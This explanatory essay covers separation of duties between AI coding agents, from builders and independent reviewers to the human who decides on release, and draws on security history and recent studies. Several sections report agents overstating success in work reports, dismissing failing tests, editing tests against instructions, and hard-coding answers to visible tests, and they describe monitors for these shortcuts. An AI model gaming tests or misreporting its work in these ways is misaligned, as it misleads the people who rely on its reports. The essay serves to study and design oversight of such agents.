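# Separation of duties between AI agents in engineering work: builders, independent reviewers and where the arrangement fails

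## What does separation of duties mean, and why apply it to AI agents?

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever carries out a consequential act should not also approve it. Accounts departments have long worked this way, and computer security adopted the rule in the 1970s and 1980s. Software teams now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that give a language model tools to write code, run it and report on the result with little supervision. In the simplest arrangement, one agent, the builder, writes or changes the code. A separate agent, the reviewer, reads the code, tests it or does both, and a person decides whether to put the software into use.

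The textbook example of separation of duties is paying an invoice. One clerk prepares a voucher, a form that states how much the company owes and to whom. A second clerk issues the cheque only after comparing the voucher with the order and the delivery note. A dishonest first clerk could invent a supplier but couldn't pay it alone. The second clerk may also notice if the first types 80,000 instead of 8,000 by mistake. Auditors call this practice segregation of duties, and it has its own heading among the control activities in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers.

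Separation of duties does not require the two clerks to have fixed jobs. One person can both prepare vouchers and issue cheques, provided that she never issues a cheque against her own voucher. Security researchers call this looser form dynamic separation of duties, because the restriction applies to each transaction rather than to the person's job. It suits AI agents, since one model can be the builder on one change and the reviewer on the next.

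### From the accounts office to computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave system designers a version of the rule called separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with the point that a two-key lock is stronger than a one-key lock, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get past the lock, according to the passage reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005).

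David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney put separation of duties at the centre of a security model in 1987. Military computer security at the time dealt mostly with secrecy, or who may read what. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that the records are right and only proper procedures have changed them. In their model, users can change protected data only by running approved programs, each of which takes the records from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which records, and refuses everything else. Someone must certify that the list keeps conflicting duties apart, so that no clerk can both prepare vouchers and issue cheques. The person who certifies a program may not run it.

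The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the proceedings as *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation very difficult to enforce by computer, but Nash and Poland described a commercial case in which software could enforce it efficiently. They also examined a product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that separated duties sensibly but failed the Clark-Wilson rules, so duties can be separated without following those rules exactly.

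For US federal agencies, separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separating, then set people's access to its systems to match. The access limits are needed because documenting a separation doesn't stop someone who still has the password. NIST gives the purpose as reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Two people acting together can still defeat the control, but someone acting alone would need an accomplice. In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit records. Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state policy based on the NIST text, lists development and testing among the functions that different individuals perform.

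### Checking for honest mistakes

Engineers of safety-critical software developed a similar arrangement, called independent verification and validation (IV&V), more to catch what good programmers had missed than to stop dishonest ones. Verification means checking whether the software matches its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking whether it meets its users' goals.

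The governing standard is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The edition that IEEE (2005) published, since superseded by one from IEEE (2025), defines independence by three parameters:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or first test any tool they share with the developers, in case a fault in the tool hides a fault in the software.
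- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the checking. The checkers choose what to examine, how and when, and they report without first asking the developers' permission.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so nobody can stop an awkward investigation by moving its money elsewhere.

Few projects have all three in full. IEEE describes weaker forms, such as internal IV&V, in which the developer's own company does the checking with other staff. Those checkers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies Press review of the Space Shuttle's flight software, adds that checkers who sit beside the developers feel peer pressure and may approve a bad group decision without realising it. But the US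 Air Force told the review committee that the farther its checkers were from the daily work, the later their findings reached the developers.

The rule therefore has two aims, to prevent deliberate abuse and to catch honest errors. NIST's AC-5 addresses abuse, IEEE 1012 mainly addresses error, and Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys protect against both accident and deception. An arrangement can serve one aim and fail the other. Suppose two clerks must sign every payment, but both look up the supplier's bank account in the same out-of-date list. A thief would still need an accomplice, but the money would go to the wrong account. Or suppose a programmer asks a careful colleague to read each of his changes but can still put them into use without her. She will catch many of his mistakes, but she can't prevent sabotage, because he can put a harmful change into use without showing it to her.

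With a pair of AI agents, we therefore need to check both whether the builder can bypass the reviewer and whether the reviewer would notice what the builder missed. Permissions can stop the builder from bypassing the reviewer, but they don't help the reviewer notice what the builder missed. That depends on the reviewer approaching the problem differently from the builder.

### How an AI agent does a coding task

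A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, passes the output back and records the results. Given a specification and access to a project's files, the agent reads the relevant parts, edits them, has the harness run the program, reads any error messages and edits again.

The builder also writes tests as it works. A test is a small program that runs the code on an input and compares the output with the expected output. When the builder decides what output to expect, the test relies on the builder's reading of the specification, even if that reading is wrong. A test that the builder wrote or chose for its own work is called a self-test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent keeps fixing its own failures until every check available to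 it passes, then declares the change ready.

On most teams, the change becomes a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for approval before anyone merges it into the shared code. Software may enforce a gate, a rule that blocks the change until stated conditions hold, for instance that all tests pass and that someone other than the author has approved.

A gate is only as good as the evidence it receives. If the builder wrote the tests, ran them and interpreted the failures, then passing results reflect the builder's own judgement of its work, and builders' reports are not always reliable. Sion and April point out that software engineering has long advised programmers against being the only testers of their own programs. They also give a newer reason for separating duties. Agents now produce more code than people can review line by line, so human control has to shift from the code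 to the evidence about it.

A reviewer needs some distance from the builder to supply that evidence, and usually gets it from a fresh context. A model's context is the text it works from in a session: its instructions, the files it has opened, the conversation so far and its own earlier reasoning. A reviewer with a fresh context works in a new session that contains none of the builder's conversation or reasoning, which is the closest an agent comes to IEEE's engineer who took no part in the development.

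### What carries over from people to agents

Sion and April adapt the three IEEE parameters of independence to AI agents. Technical independence means that the reviewer shares none of the builder's conversation, rationale or working files, and it may also run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the software loop that drives the builder must not start, configure or stop the reviewer. They replace financial independence with incentive independence, which means that the reviewer's objective must not depend on the builder's success. For example, a reviewer rewarded when the tests pass has the same incentive as the builder.

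The technical part looks the weakest. Two agents may be copies of one model, whereas two human engineers differ in their schooling and bad habits. Giving the reviewer a fresh context removes the builder's conversation but not what both copies learned in training. The two may therefore make correlated errors, meaning they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. IEEE's warning about internal checkers who share the developers' assumptions applies to such a pair at least as strongly as to colleagues in one company.

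Deterrence also carries over poorly to agents. AC-5 works partly because a thief's would-be accomplice could lose their job and go to prison. An agent has no career or legal liability, so such threats can't keep a builder honest or a reviewer diligent. The Air Force also believed that the presence of a capable checking team gave developers an incentive to do better work. That effect depends on developers minding being found out, and extending it to agents would be a guess. But the peer pressure that worried the National Academies Press committee has no obvious counterpart in a new session, at least as long as the builder's arguments for its own work are kept out of it. A new session also starts in seconds, which can avoid much of the delay the Air Force complained of.

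Access is clearly easier to separate for agents than for people. A clerk can lend a colleague her password, but an agent acts through passwords and access tokens that its operators issue, and software can limit exactly what these allow. A reviewer's token may allow it to read the code but not change it, while a builder's may allow it to propose a change but not approve one. NIST worded AC-5 for individuals and roles, but AC-6, the control on least privilege, already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent is such a process. This separation works only if someone has set the limits and the agents cannot get around them. If both agents run under one engineer's account, the gate cannot distinguish the author from the approver because they share an identity.

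### A payment that must not happen twice

One of Sion and April's examples is the requirement that retrying a request to a payment service must never charge the customer twice.

The danger comes from networks that lose messages. Suppose a shop's software sends a payment request and the service charges the customer's card, but the reply goes missing. The software can't tell a lost reply from a lost request, so it tries again. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to the payment and repeats on every retry (an operation is idempotent if doing it again has no further effect). The service charges the card when it first receives the label and stores the outcome under it. If the same label arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without charging the card.

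This code can look right and still be wrong in several ways. If the service charges first and stores the label afterwards, a crash between the steps leaves no record of the payment, and the retry charges again. If two retries arrive at the same moment, both may look up the label before either has stored it. If the service ties the label to a login session instead of to the customer, someone who logs in again before retrying pays twice. Sion and April revised their own test service's specification to settle that last point explicitly.

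The builder receives the specification, writes the code that handles the labels, writes self-tests, runs them and opens a pull request. All three faulty versions would pass an obvious self-test that sends the same request twice, one after the other, and expects a single charge.

The reviewer starts from the same specification in a fresh context. It works out which sequences of events could produce a second charge and tries them: a lost reply followed by a retry, two retries at once, and a retry after a new login. When one of them breaks the code, the reviewer reports the sequence and the result, and leaves the repair to the builder. In Sion and April's specimen report, the verdict is to block the change because retrying a payment that had timed out left two transactions on record. The report also lists one case the reviewer did not verify, simultaneous retries that reach different running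 copies of the service, because the test environment could not reproduce it.

A person makes the decisions that neither agent can settle from the text. Before any code is written, a person approves the requirement and answers the questions it leaves open, such as whether an empty label counts as a label. After the agents finish, a person reads the evidence and decides whether to release the software even though simultaneous retries haven't been tested. If the service charges somebody twice, the complaint will go to the company and the people who released the software.

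## Why not trust the builder's own tests and reports?

If the payment service had no reviewer, the person deciding whether to release it would have only the builder's code, its passing self-tests and its message that retries are now safe. All of that could be accurate. But the builder may have claimed more than its records support, or misread the specification and repeated the mistake in both the code and the tests. It may also have written correct code but left some of the behaviour untested, or fitted the code to the tests it could see instead of to the specification.

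A check that exposes one problem with a builder's tests or reports can miss others. Comparing the builder's report with its command log will show if a test never ran, but not if a test that did run checked for the wrong result.

### Reports that claim more than the records show

A builder might run only one test, which sends the same payment request twice in a row, and then report that no customer can ever pay twice. The test log shows only that a single retry, sent after the original request had finished, did not cause a second charge.

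In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary work. They randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between coding agents and developers of public projects who agreed to log their sessions. They took one complete work report from each session that had one, then excluded reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One author checked the claims in each report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgements.

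They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if it asserted something specific that went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records couldn't settle stayed unresolved. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share for these reports could be higher, given the unresolved claims. It could be quite different in company projects, which the collection leaves out.

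The definition does not depend on intent. An unfaithful claim may be a lie, a miscount or a hasty inference, and an unsupported claim can even turn out to be true. One agent added four files to a folder of six and reported a total of 14, which looks more like bad arithmetic than deceit. Another ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line confirming that the check had run, and reported that everything was clean.

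To sort the errors into types, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted was wrong or unsupported. They found four categories, and some claims belonged to more than one:

- Overstated success accounted for 235 claims (69%). The agent announced finished work or working functions that its records did not establish.
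- Misreported observations accounted for 45 claims (13%), such as a wrong count or a wrong account of what a check had found.
- Faulty technical explanations accounted for 42 claims (12%), often a guess about the cause of a fault that the agent presented as established.
- Misattributed evidence accounted for 28 claims (8%). In one case an agent reported that its new fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

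These shares describe errors that users noticed, so the mix among the 435 sampled reports may differ.

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that the job was done. But it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. A reader who saw 225 passing tests would have had little reason to doubt the report.

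Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pull the averages up. These figures exclude the time users spent thinking or checking on their own. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of it was probably about the broken software rather than the report.

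Agents' reports look even less reliable when the work has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined what agents claimed about tasks they had failed. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of failures. A pattern-matching program classified their closing messages, and a human check of 200 cases agreed with it 91.5% of the time. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps, they claimed success in 76% of failures. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database themselves, so nobody had to interpret their wording.

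The AppWorld figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o. It covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two entered "success" whenever they finished. It is also a share of failures, not of all tasks, so we can't compare it directly with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found.

In a third customer-service setting, a telephone company, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in that setting could also check the state of the system. This may explain the low rate, and it is the effect one would hope for from separation of duties. Advani offers the explanation only as a hypothesis because it rests on one setting with 15 false successes.

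The two studies seem to disagree on whether a second model can catch false claims just by reading the transcript. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each with the earlier records, guided by the four categories. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

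Advani's model judges did little better than guessing at telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service conversations. Advani scored them by how often a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier trained on word patterns did better. It caught 72% of the false successes while flagging a tenth of the conversations, though half of its flags were wrong.

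The difference probably comes partly from the models, since Advani's judges were older, and partly from asking for one overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim comparison. The studies also used different standards for grading. Yang and colleagues compared their detector with people who had read the same records, while Advani compared the judges' verdicts with the actual state of the customer database. A detector could agree perfectly with human readers and still miss a fault that left no trace in the records.

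### Tests that share the builder's mistakes or leave cases out

A report can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose the builder takes "retry" to mean a repeated request within one login session. It ties the payment label to the session, writes a test that retries within a session and correctly reports that the test passes. A customer who retries after logging in again is charged twice, but rerunning the test won't reveal this because the code and the test rest on the same misreading.

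*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested how much a passing self-test reveals. It gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's own code from the stage before. The agents could write and run any tests they liked. Hidden tests checked every stage against the specification, and the agents saw neither these tests nor their results.

The agents finished 74% of stages with their self-tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test. A passing self-test was therefore a very weak sign that a stage would pass the hidden tests. This was also true of the strongest agent in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose stages passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing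 one.

When an agent's self-tests passed, its code also passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time if the agent had failed the previous stage, compared with 71.3% if it had passed. Most of this drop comes from the faulty code the agent was building on. Regardless of self-test results, 22.6% of stages after a failure passed the hidden tests, compared with 70.2% of stages after a pass. Stages with passing self-tests therefore did only one or two percentage points better in either case. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

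Incomplete testing is only part of the problem, because a test can exercise the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues identified 239 stages that failed hidden tests even though the agent's self-tests had passed, its checks had exercised every acceptance criterion, and no error had carried over from the previous stage. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounted for 54% of these failures, and missed cases or unfinished work for another 24%.

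Most of the failures are unlikely to be due to hidden tests that demanded things no agent could have known. The first author took 60 of these stages and traced the first expectation that the code failed to meet in each. A specification stated that expectation explicitly in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the code that the agent had started with. Other people might have judged some cases differently.

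Agents also dismissed failures in their own tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or older than it. It could have checked whether its change caused the failure by running the same test on the starting code, but it did so in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the other dismissals may have been right, since many of these stages passed the hidden tests.

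Three language models labelled the agents' behaviour for this analysis. One was a Tencent model that was also being tested, and the study came largely from that model's developers. In a blind check, the first author agreed with 91% of the labels for the last self-test result, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain why the signal was so weak.

A builder's own tests can have gaps even when the builder has understood everything. Suppose it ties the label to the customer, as the specification requires, but never writes a test that logs in again before retrying. The service works until, six months later, another agent reorganises the login code and ties the label to the session by mistake. All the old tests still pass, but customers start paying twice.

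Sion and April saw the first half of this in their own payment service. The builder's code handled the label correctly in every run, but the builder's own tests never caught a seeded fault (an error the experimenters had added on purpose) that tied the label to the session. The builder had chosen what to test and had not anticipated this case.

### Work fitted to the visible tests

A person often supplies some of the visible tests that a builder works to pass. The payment project, for example, might have one test for retries and another for refunds. If the builder's code deletes the stored label whenever it refunds a payment, both tests pass, but a delayed retry that arrives after the refund charges the customer again. The builder may not have intended this, since the tests gave it no reason to consider a retry after a refund.

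With hidden tests, we can measure the evaluation gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. If the payment code passes all 20 visible tests and 14 of 20 hidden ones, the gap is 100% minus 70%, or 30 percentage points. A positive gap means the visible results overstate how well the code meets the specification. A gap of zero does not prove the code correct, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

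*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a program that reads a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might separately join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while one hidden query does all three. The specification requires the combinations to work, and the researchers' reference programs pass both sets of tests, so a correct program would show no gap.

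Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on almost every task, but their results on hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden test scores, and weaker models generally did worse than stronger ones. Larger programs were also more prone to severe gaps. The gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the data followed this trend only loosely.

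Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap", after the term for raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features couldn't work together. One such program, a database, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests are also harder, so some of the gap reflects lack of skill, though the cause matters little to someone deciding whether to release the database.

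The clearest exploit came in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent's program matched the visible test inputs to stored answers, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. A team could create the same problem by generating ten versions of a change and keeping the one that passes the most tests.

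Adding more visible tests had mixed results. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has no signal that something is wrong.

Asking agents to look for shortcuts in their own work did not reliably help either. An earlier version of the study counted runs that improved the visible score without improving a more realistic hidden score. In one set-up, the agent reviewed its work for signs of this whenever the visible score rose. With these reviews, the share of such runs fell from 79% to 59% on tasks to speed up code for graphics processors, but rose from 44% to 65% on a set of optimisation problems.

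Human supervision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, using a standard collection of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the remaining failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard collection doesn't test for this, since it checks only that valid programs work.

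SpecBench cannot easily separate shortcuts from lack of skill. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks with no honest way to pass. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the specification, for instance by expecting the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. They told agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed the specification would fail, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut.

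With a single expected test result changed in each task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they involved repairing real projects with many files, and 2.9% when they were self-contained programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them without following the specification.

How often agents took shortcuts depended heavily on their instructions. On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the many-file projects, the equivalent change in wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. But when agents there could also hand a faulty task back to a person, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought shortcuts close to zero, but agents also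 did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to detect the shortcuts afterwards. The monitors caught 86 to 89% of them in the puzzles but only 42 to 65% in the larger projects, which are closer to the changes that software teams review.

These figures come from tests of 2025 models on tasks that the researchers had designed so that no solution could both pass the tests and follow the specification. Real projects do contain false oracles, which are tests that demand the wrong result and so fail correct code, but the outcome of most tasks doesn't depend on one. The 76% is therefore how often GPT-5 took shortcuts when the tests and the specification conflicted, not how often it did so in everyday work.

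### Where researchers found little or no gap

Shortcuts look much rarer in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and harness a few small projects, each with a correct approach, a shortcut that would look finished, and a hidden check. Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of OpenAI and Google, did so twice.

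Parikh also compared agents' final messages with their command logs. He counted runs in which the agent said tests had passed when it had never run them, didn't mention a destructive command, or changed files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, and most of the other agents never did. The agents differed far more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, and Claude Code never did.

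Twelve runs is a small sample for any one agent. An agent that took the shortcut one time in ten would have a better than one-in-four chance of never taking it in 12 runs. But the results for all 14 agents together suggest that shortcuts are uncommon on small jobs where the agent can do the work or admit that it is unfinished.

Sion and April found no gap in their main experiment, where the builder's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. The builder was a strong model, the services were small, and the specifications were unusually precise, down to whether a payment label belongs to the customer or the session. The one gap in their earlier pilot came from hidden tests that required behaviour the specification had left open. Hidden tests can therefore be at fault too, and a gap needs investigating before anyone blames the builder.

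The programs in these two studies were much smaller than those in SpecBench and FeatureArc, so they had fewer features that could interfere with one another. The builder also made one program from one specification, so it did not have to extend its own undetected mistakes. In FeatureArc, agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. SpecBench's search software repeatedly prompted for improvements and often chose between versions by their visible scores, which gave shortcuts more chances to appear and survive.

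I expect a strong builder's tests and report to be right fairly often on a small, precisely specified change, especially if the builder can report that something is wrong and stop. I would trust them much less on a large program or a feature that has grown over several stages. A team can't judge from passing tests alone how far to trust them. In SpecBench, stronger and weaker models scored almost the same on the visible tests, and the differences appeared only on tests the builders had never seen.

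## How is the work divided between builder, reviewer and human?

AgentCoder (2023), an early attempt at separating duties, had one agent write the code and another write the tests. Sion and April point out that it used the tests to improve the code rather than to decide whether to release it. Once a reviewer's findings can hold up a release, someone has to decide what each agent may see, what it may do and who can overrule it.

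Few of the recipes that developers share for running coding agents in a loop separate the agent that does the work from the one that checks it. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 published recipes and found that nine made this separation, while 39 used a single agent. All 50 came from one catalogue, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Sion and April's framework is the most explicit about who does what. It has five principles:

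- No self-certification: nothing the builder produces, including its tests, counts as evidence on its own.
- Information asymmetry: the builder never sees the reviewer's tests, only failing cases that it can reproduce.
- Specification before code: the reviewer writes its first tests before it sees the program, and can't change them afterwards.
- Verify, do not repair: the reviewer demonstrates faults and leaves the fixing to the builder.
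- Explicit residual uncertainty: the reviewer reports on each requirement separately, including what it did not verify, and a person decides on the release.

Three companies have described systems they built and use. In Block's *Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025), a "player" builds and a "coach" reviews. Anthropic has published a three-agent harness, covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), in which a planner writes the specification, a generator builds and an evaluator reviews. Anthropic also sells a review service, introduced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that checks the company's own code.

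| Arrangement | Who defines "done" | What the reviewer does about a fault | Rounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sion and April | A person approves a contract | Returns a failing case | Up to 3 in their study | A person |
| Block | One statement of requirements for both agents | Lists the fixes needed | Typically up to 10 | The reviewer |
| Anthropic's three-agent harness | Builder and reviewer negotiate | Fails the work and describes the fault | 5 to 15 for web page designs | The reviewer, using fixed thresholds |
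| Cloudflare | Company instructions to each reviewer | Comments, and blocks serious faults | 2.7 reviews per change on average | The reviewer, unless a person overrides it |
| Anthropic's Code Review | The team's existing process | Comments only | One review per pull request, per update or on request | A person |

Only Sion and April ran a controlled experiment, and it covered parts of their framework. The three companies' claims about their own systems are all self-reported.

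### Agreeing on what must be shown

Sion and April's framework requires a person to approve a Verification Contract before the builder writes any code for the payment service. The contract accompanies the specification and defines what someone must demonstrate before the team accepts the service. For each requirement, it lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could prove false, and the evidence each guarantee needs.

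A contract for the payment service might guarantee that a payment is charged only once, even if a reply is lost, two retries arrive at the same time, or a retry comes from a new login. As evidence, it might require tests that send long random sequences of requests, and proof that those tests catch every fault planted in the code that handles the labels. It would also list any questions the specification leaves open.

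The contract is written before the code, so the builder can't redefine success to suit its code. The person also has less to read, because the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than with the amount of code. An agent may draft the contract, but that agent has to belong to the reviewing side.

The drawback is that a person has to do careful work before anything runs, and may still approve a contract that omits the case that matters. Sion and April regard working out what to verify from a specification, without inventing requirements, as an unsolved problem. They also did not test the contract, because the reviewers in their study worked directly from the specification. Their example contract includes the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which no reviewer in the study raised.

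In Anthropic's three-agent harness, the planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. For each stage of the work, the builder proposes what it will make and how to check it, and the reviewer asks for changes until the two agree. The agreement for the level editor of a video game maker had 27 criteria. This negotiation takes no human time, but if the builder and reviewer misread the request in the same way, their agreement will contain the mistake. Rajasekaran kept the planner away from detailed technical decisions for a similar reason, because a mistake there would spread into all the later work.

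### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

The builder now writes the payment code and its self-tests. Under Sion and April's framework, the reviewer sees neither during the first phase of its work. It gets the specification, the contract and the service's public interface, meaning the requests the service accepts and the form of its replies. It uses these to write tests for each guarantee, including tests of sequences that must never succeed, such as refunding a payment that never went through.

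In the second phase, the reviewer can read the code but not edit it, and can add tests but not change the earlier ones. One way to find gaps in the tests is mutation analysis, in which software makes small changes to the program and runs the tests on each altered copy. If an altered copy passes, the tests have a gap, and the reviewer tries to write a test that fills it. The reviewer also tries unusual inputs near any limits it finds in the code.

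Each phase leads reviewers to different tests. The specification ties each payment label to a customer, so a reviewer who has read only the specification might test a retry after a new login. A reviewer who reads the code might notice that it charges the card before storing the label, and simulate a crash between the two steps.

Starting with the specification lets the reviewer base its tests on its own reading of it. A reviewer who starts with the code may absorb the builder's reading, including any mistakes. But a reviewer who has not seen the code can make its own mistakes in reading the specification and write tests that expect the wrong results.

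Sion and April measured both orders on 46 seeded faults in three small services, with five runs of each. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A reviewer working only from the specification caught 90.6%, one that saw the code from the start caught 93.7%, and one that completed both phases caught 95.4%. The two-phase reviewer used about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), while the specification-only reviewer used 67,000.

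Seeing the code early did no harm in these results. But the builder's code was correct in every run, so it contained no misreading of the specification for the reviewer to absorb, and the main argument for starting with the specification remains untested. On one of the three services, the results were the same for the builder's tests and all of these reviewers.

Starting with the specification helped reviewers find gaps in it. Sion and April had deliberately not specified whether an empty payment label is valid. Reviewers that began without the code raised the question in eight of ten runs, while reviewers using the same model that had the code from the start never did. A reviewer using another company's model also began with the specification but didn't raise the question.

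Teams must also choose whether to show the reviewer the builder's reasoning. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recommends against showing it because the builder's diagnosis anchors the reviewer. GitLab, which makes software for hosting code and managing changes to it, gives similar advice.

The measured benefit is smaller than this advice suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and compared four kinds of review. Song scored each by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the session that produced the work and 23.8% for a separate reviewer that knew the background. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fresh session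 clearly beat only a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

Song's fresh reviewers may have been at a disadvantage because they saw only the finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the same-session reviewers they were compared with could also see the original request. A reviewer of the payment service would have the specification, so the experiment doesn't quite match the arrangement that Sion and April propose.

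Rajasekaran's reason for using a separate reviewer is more practical. He found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. His early reviewers found real faults, but then concluded that the faults were minor and approved the work anyway. He needed several rounds of reading their logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with and rewriting the instructions before the grading seemed reasonable.

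A reviewer can also know too little. Cloudflare's reviewers receive the author's description of a change and the comments on it, but Cloudflare says they lack the full context of why engineers designed a system the way they did. A team could give the reviewer the facts that constrain a design and withhold only the builder's argument that its code is right.

### What the reviewer may do about a fault

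If the reviewer finds that a retry after a new login charges the customer twice, it could comment on the fault, block the change, write a test that demonstrates the fault, or repair the code.

Anthropic's Code Review comments on pull requests but neither approves nor blocks them, according to the company's help page. Several agents search the change in parallel, each for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves. Because the reviews are only comments, a false alarm takes somebody only a minute to read, but a correct finding has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

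In Cloudflare's system, up to seven specialist agents review a change for matters such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, drops speculative ones and reads the source code itself when it is unsure. It blocks the change if any finding is critical, meaning the problem would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it. It still approves otherwise clean code with a single warning. A person who has to ship an urgent fix can comment "break glass" to force an approval, whatever the agents found.

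Cloudflare put much of its effort into stopping reviewers from reporting too many problems. Its first attempt used one general prompt and produced vague suggestions and imaginary errors. Each specialist reviewer now has a list of things not to report, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions or problems in code that the change doesn't affect.

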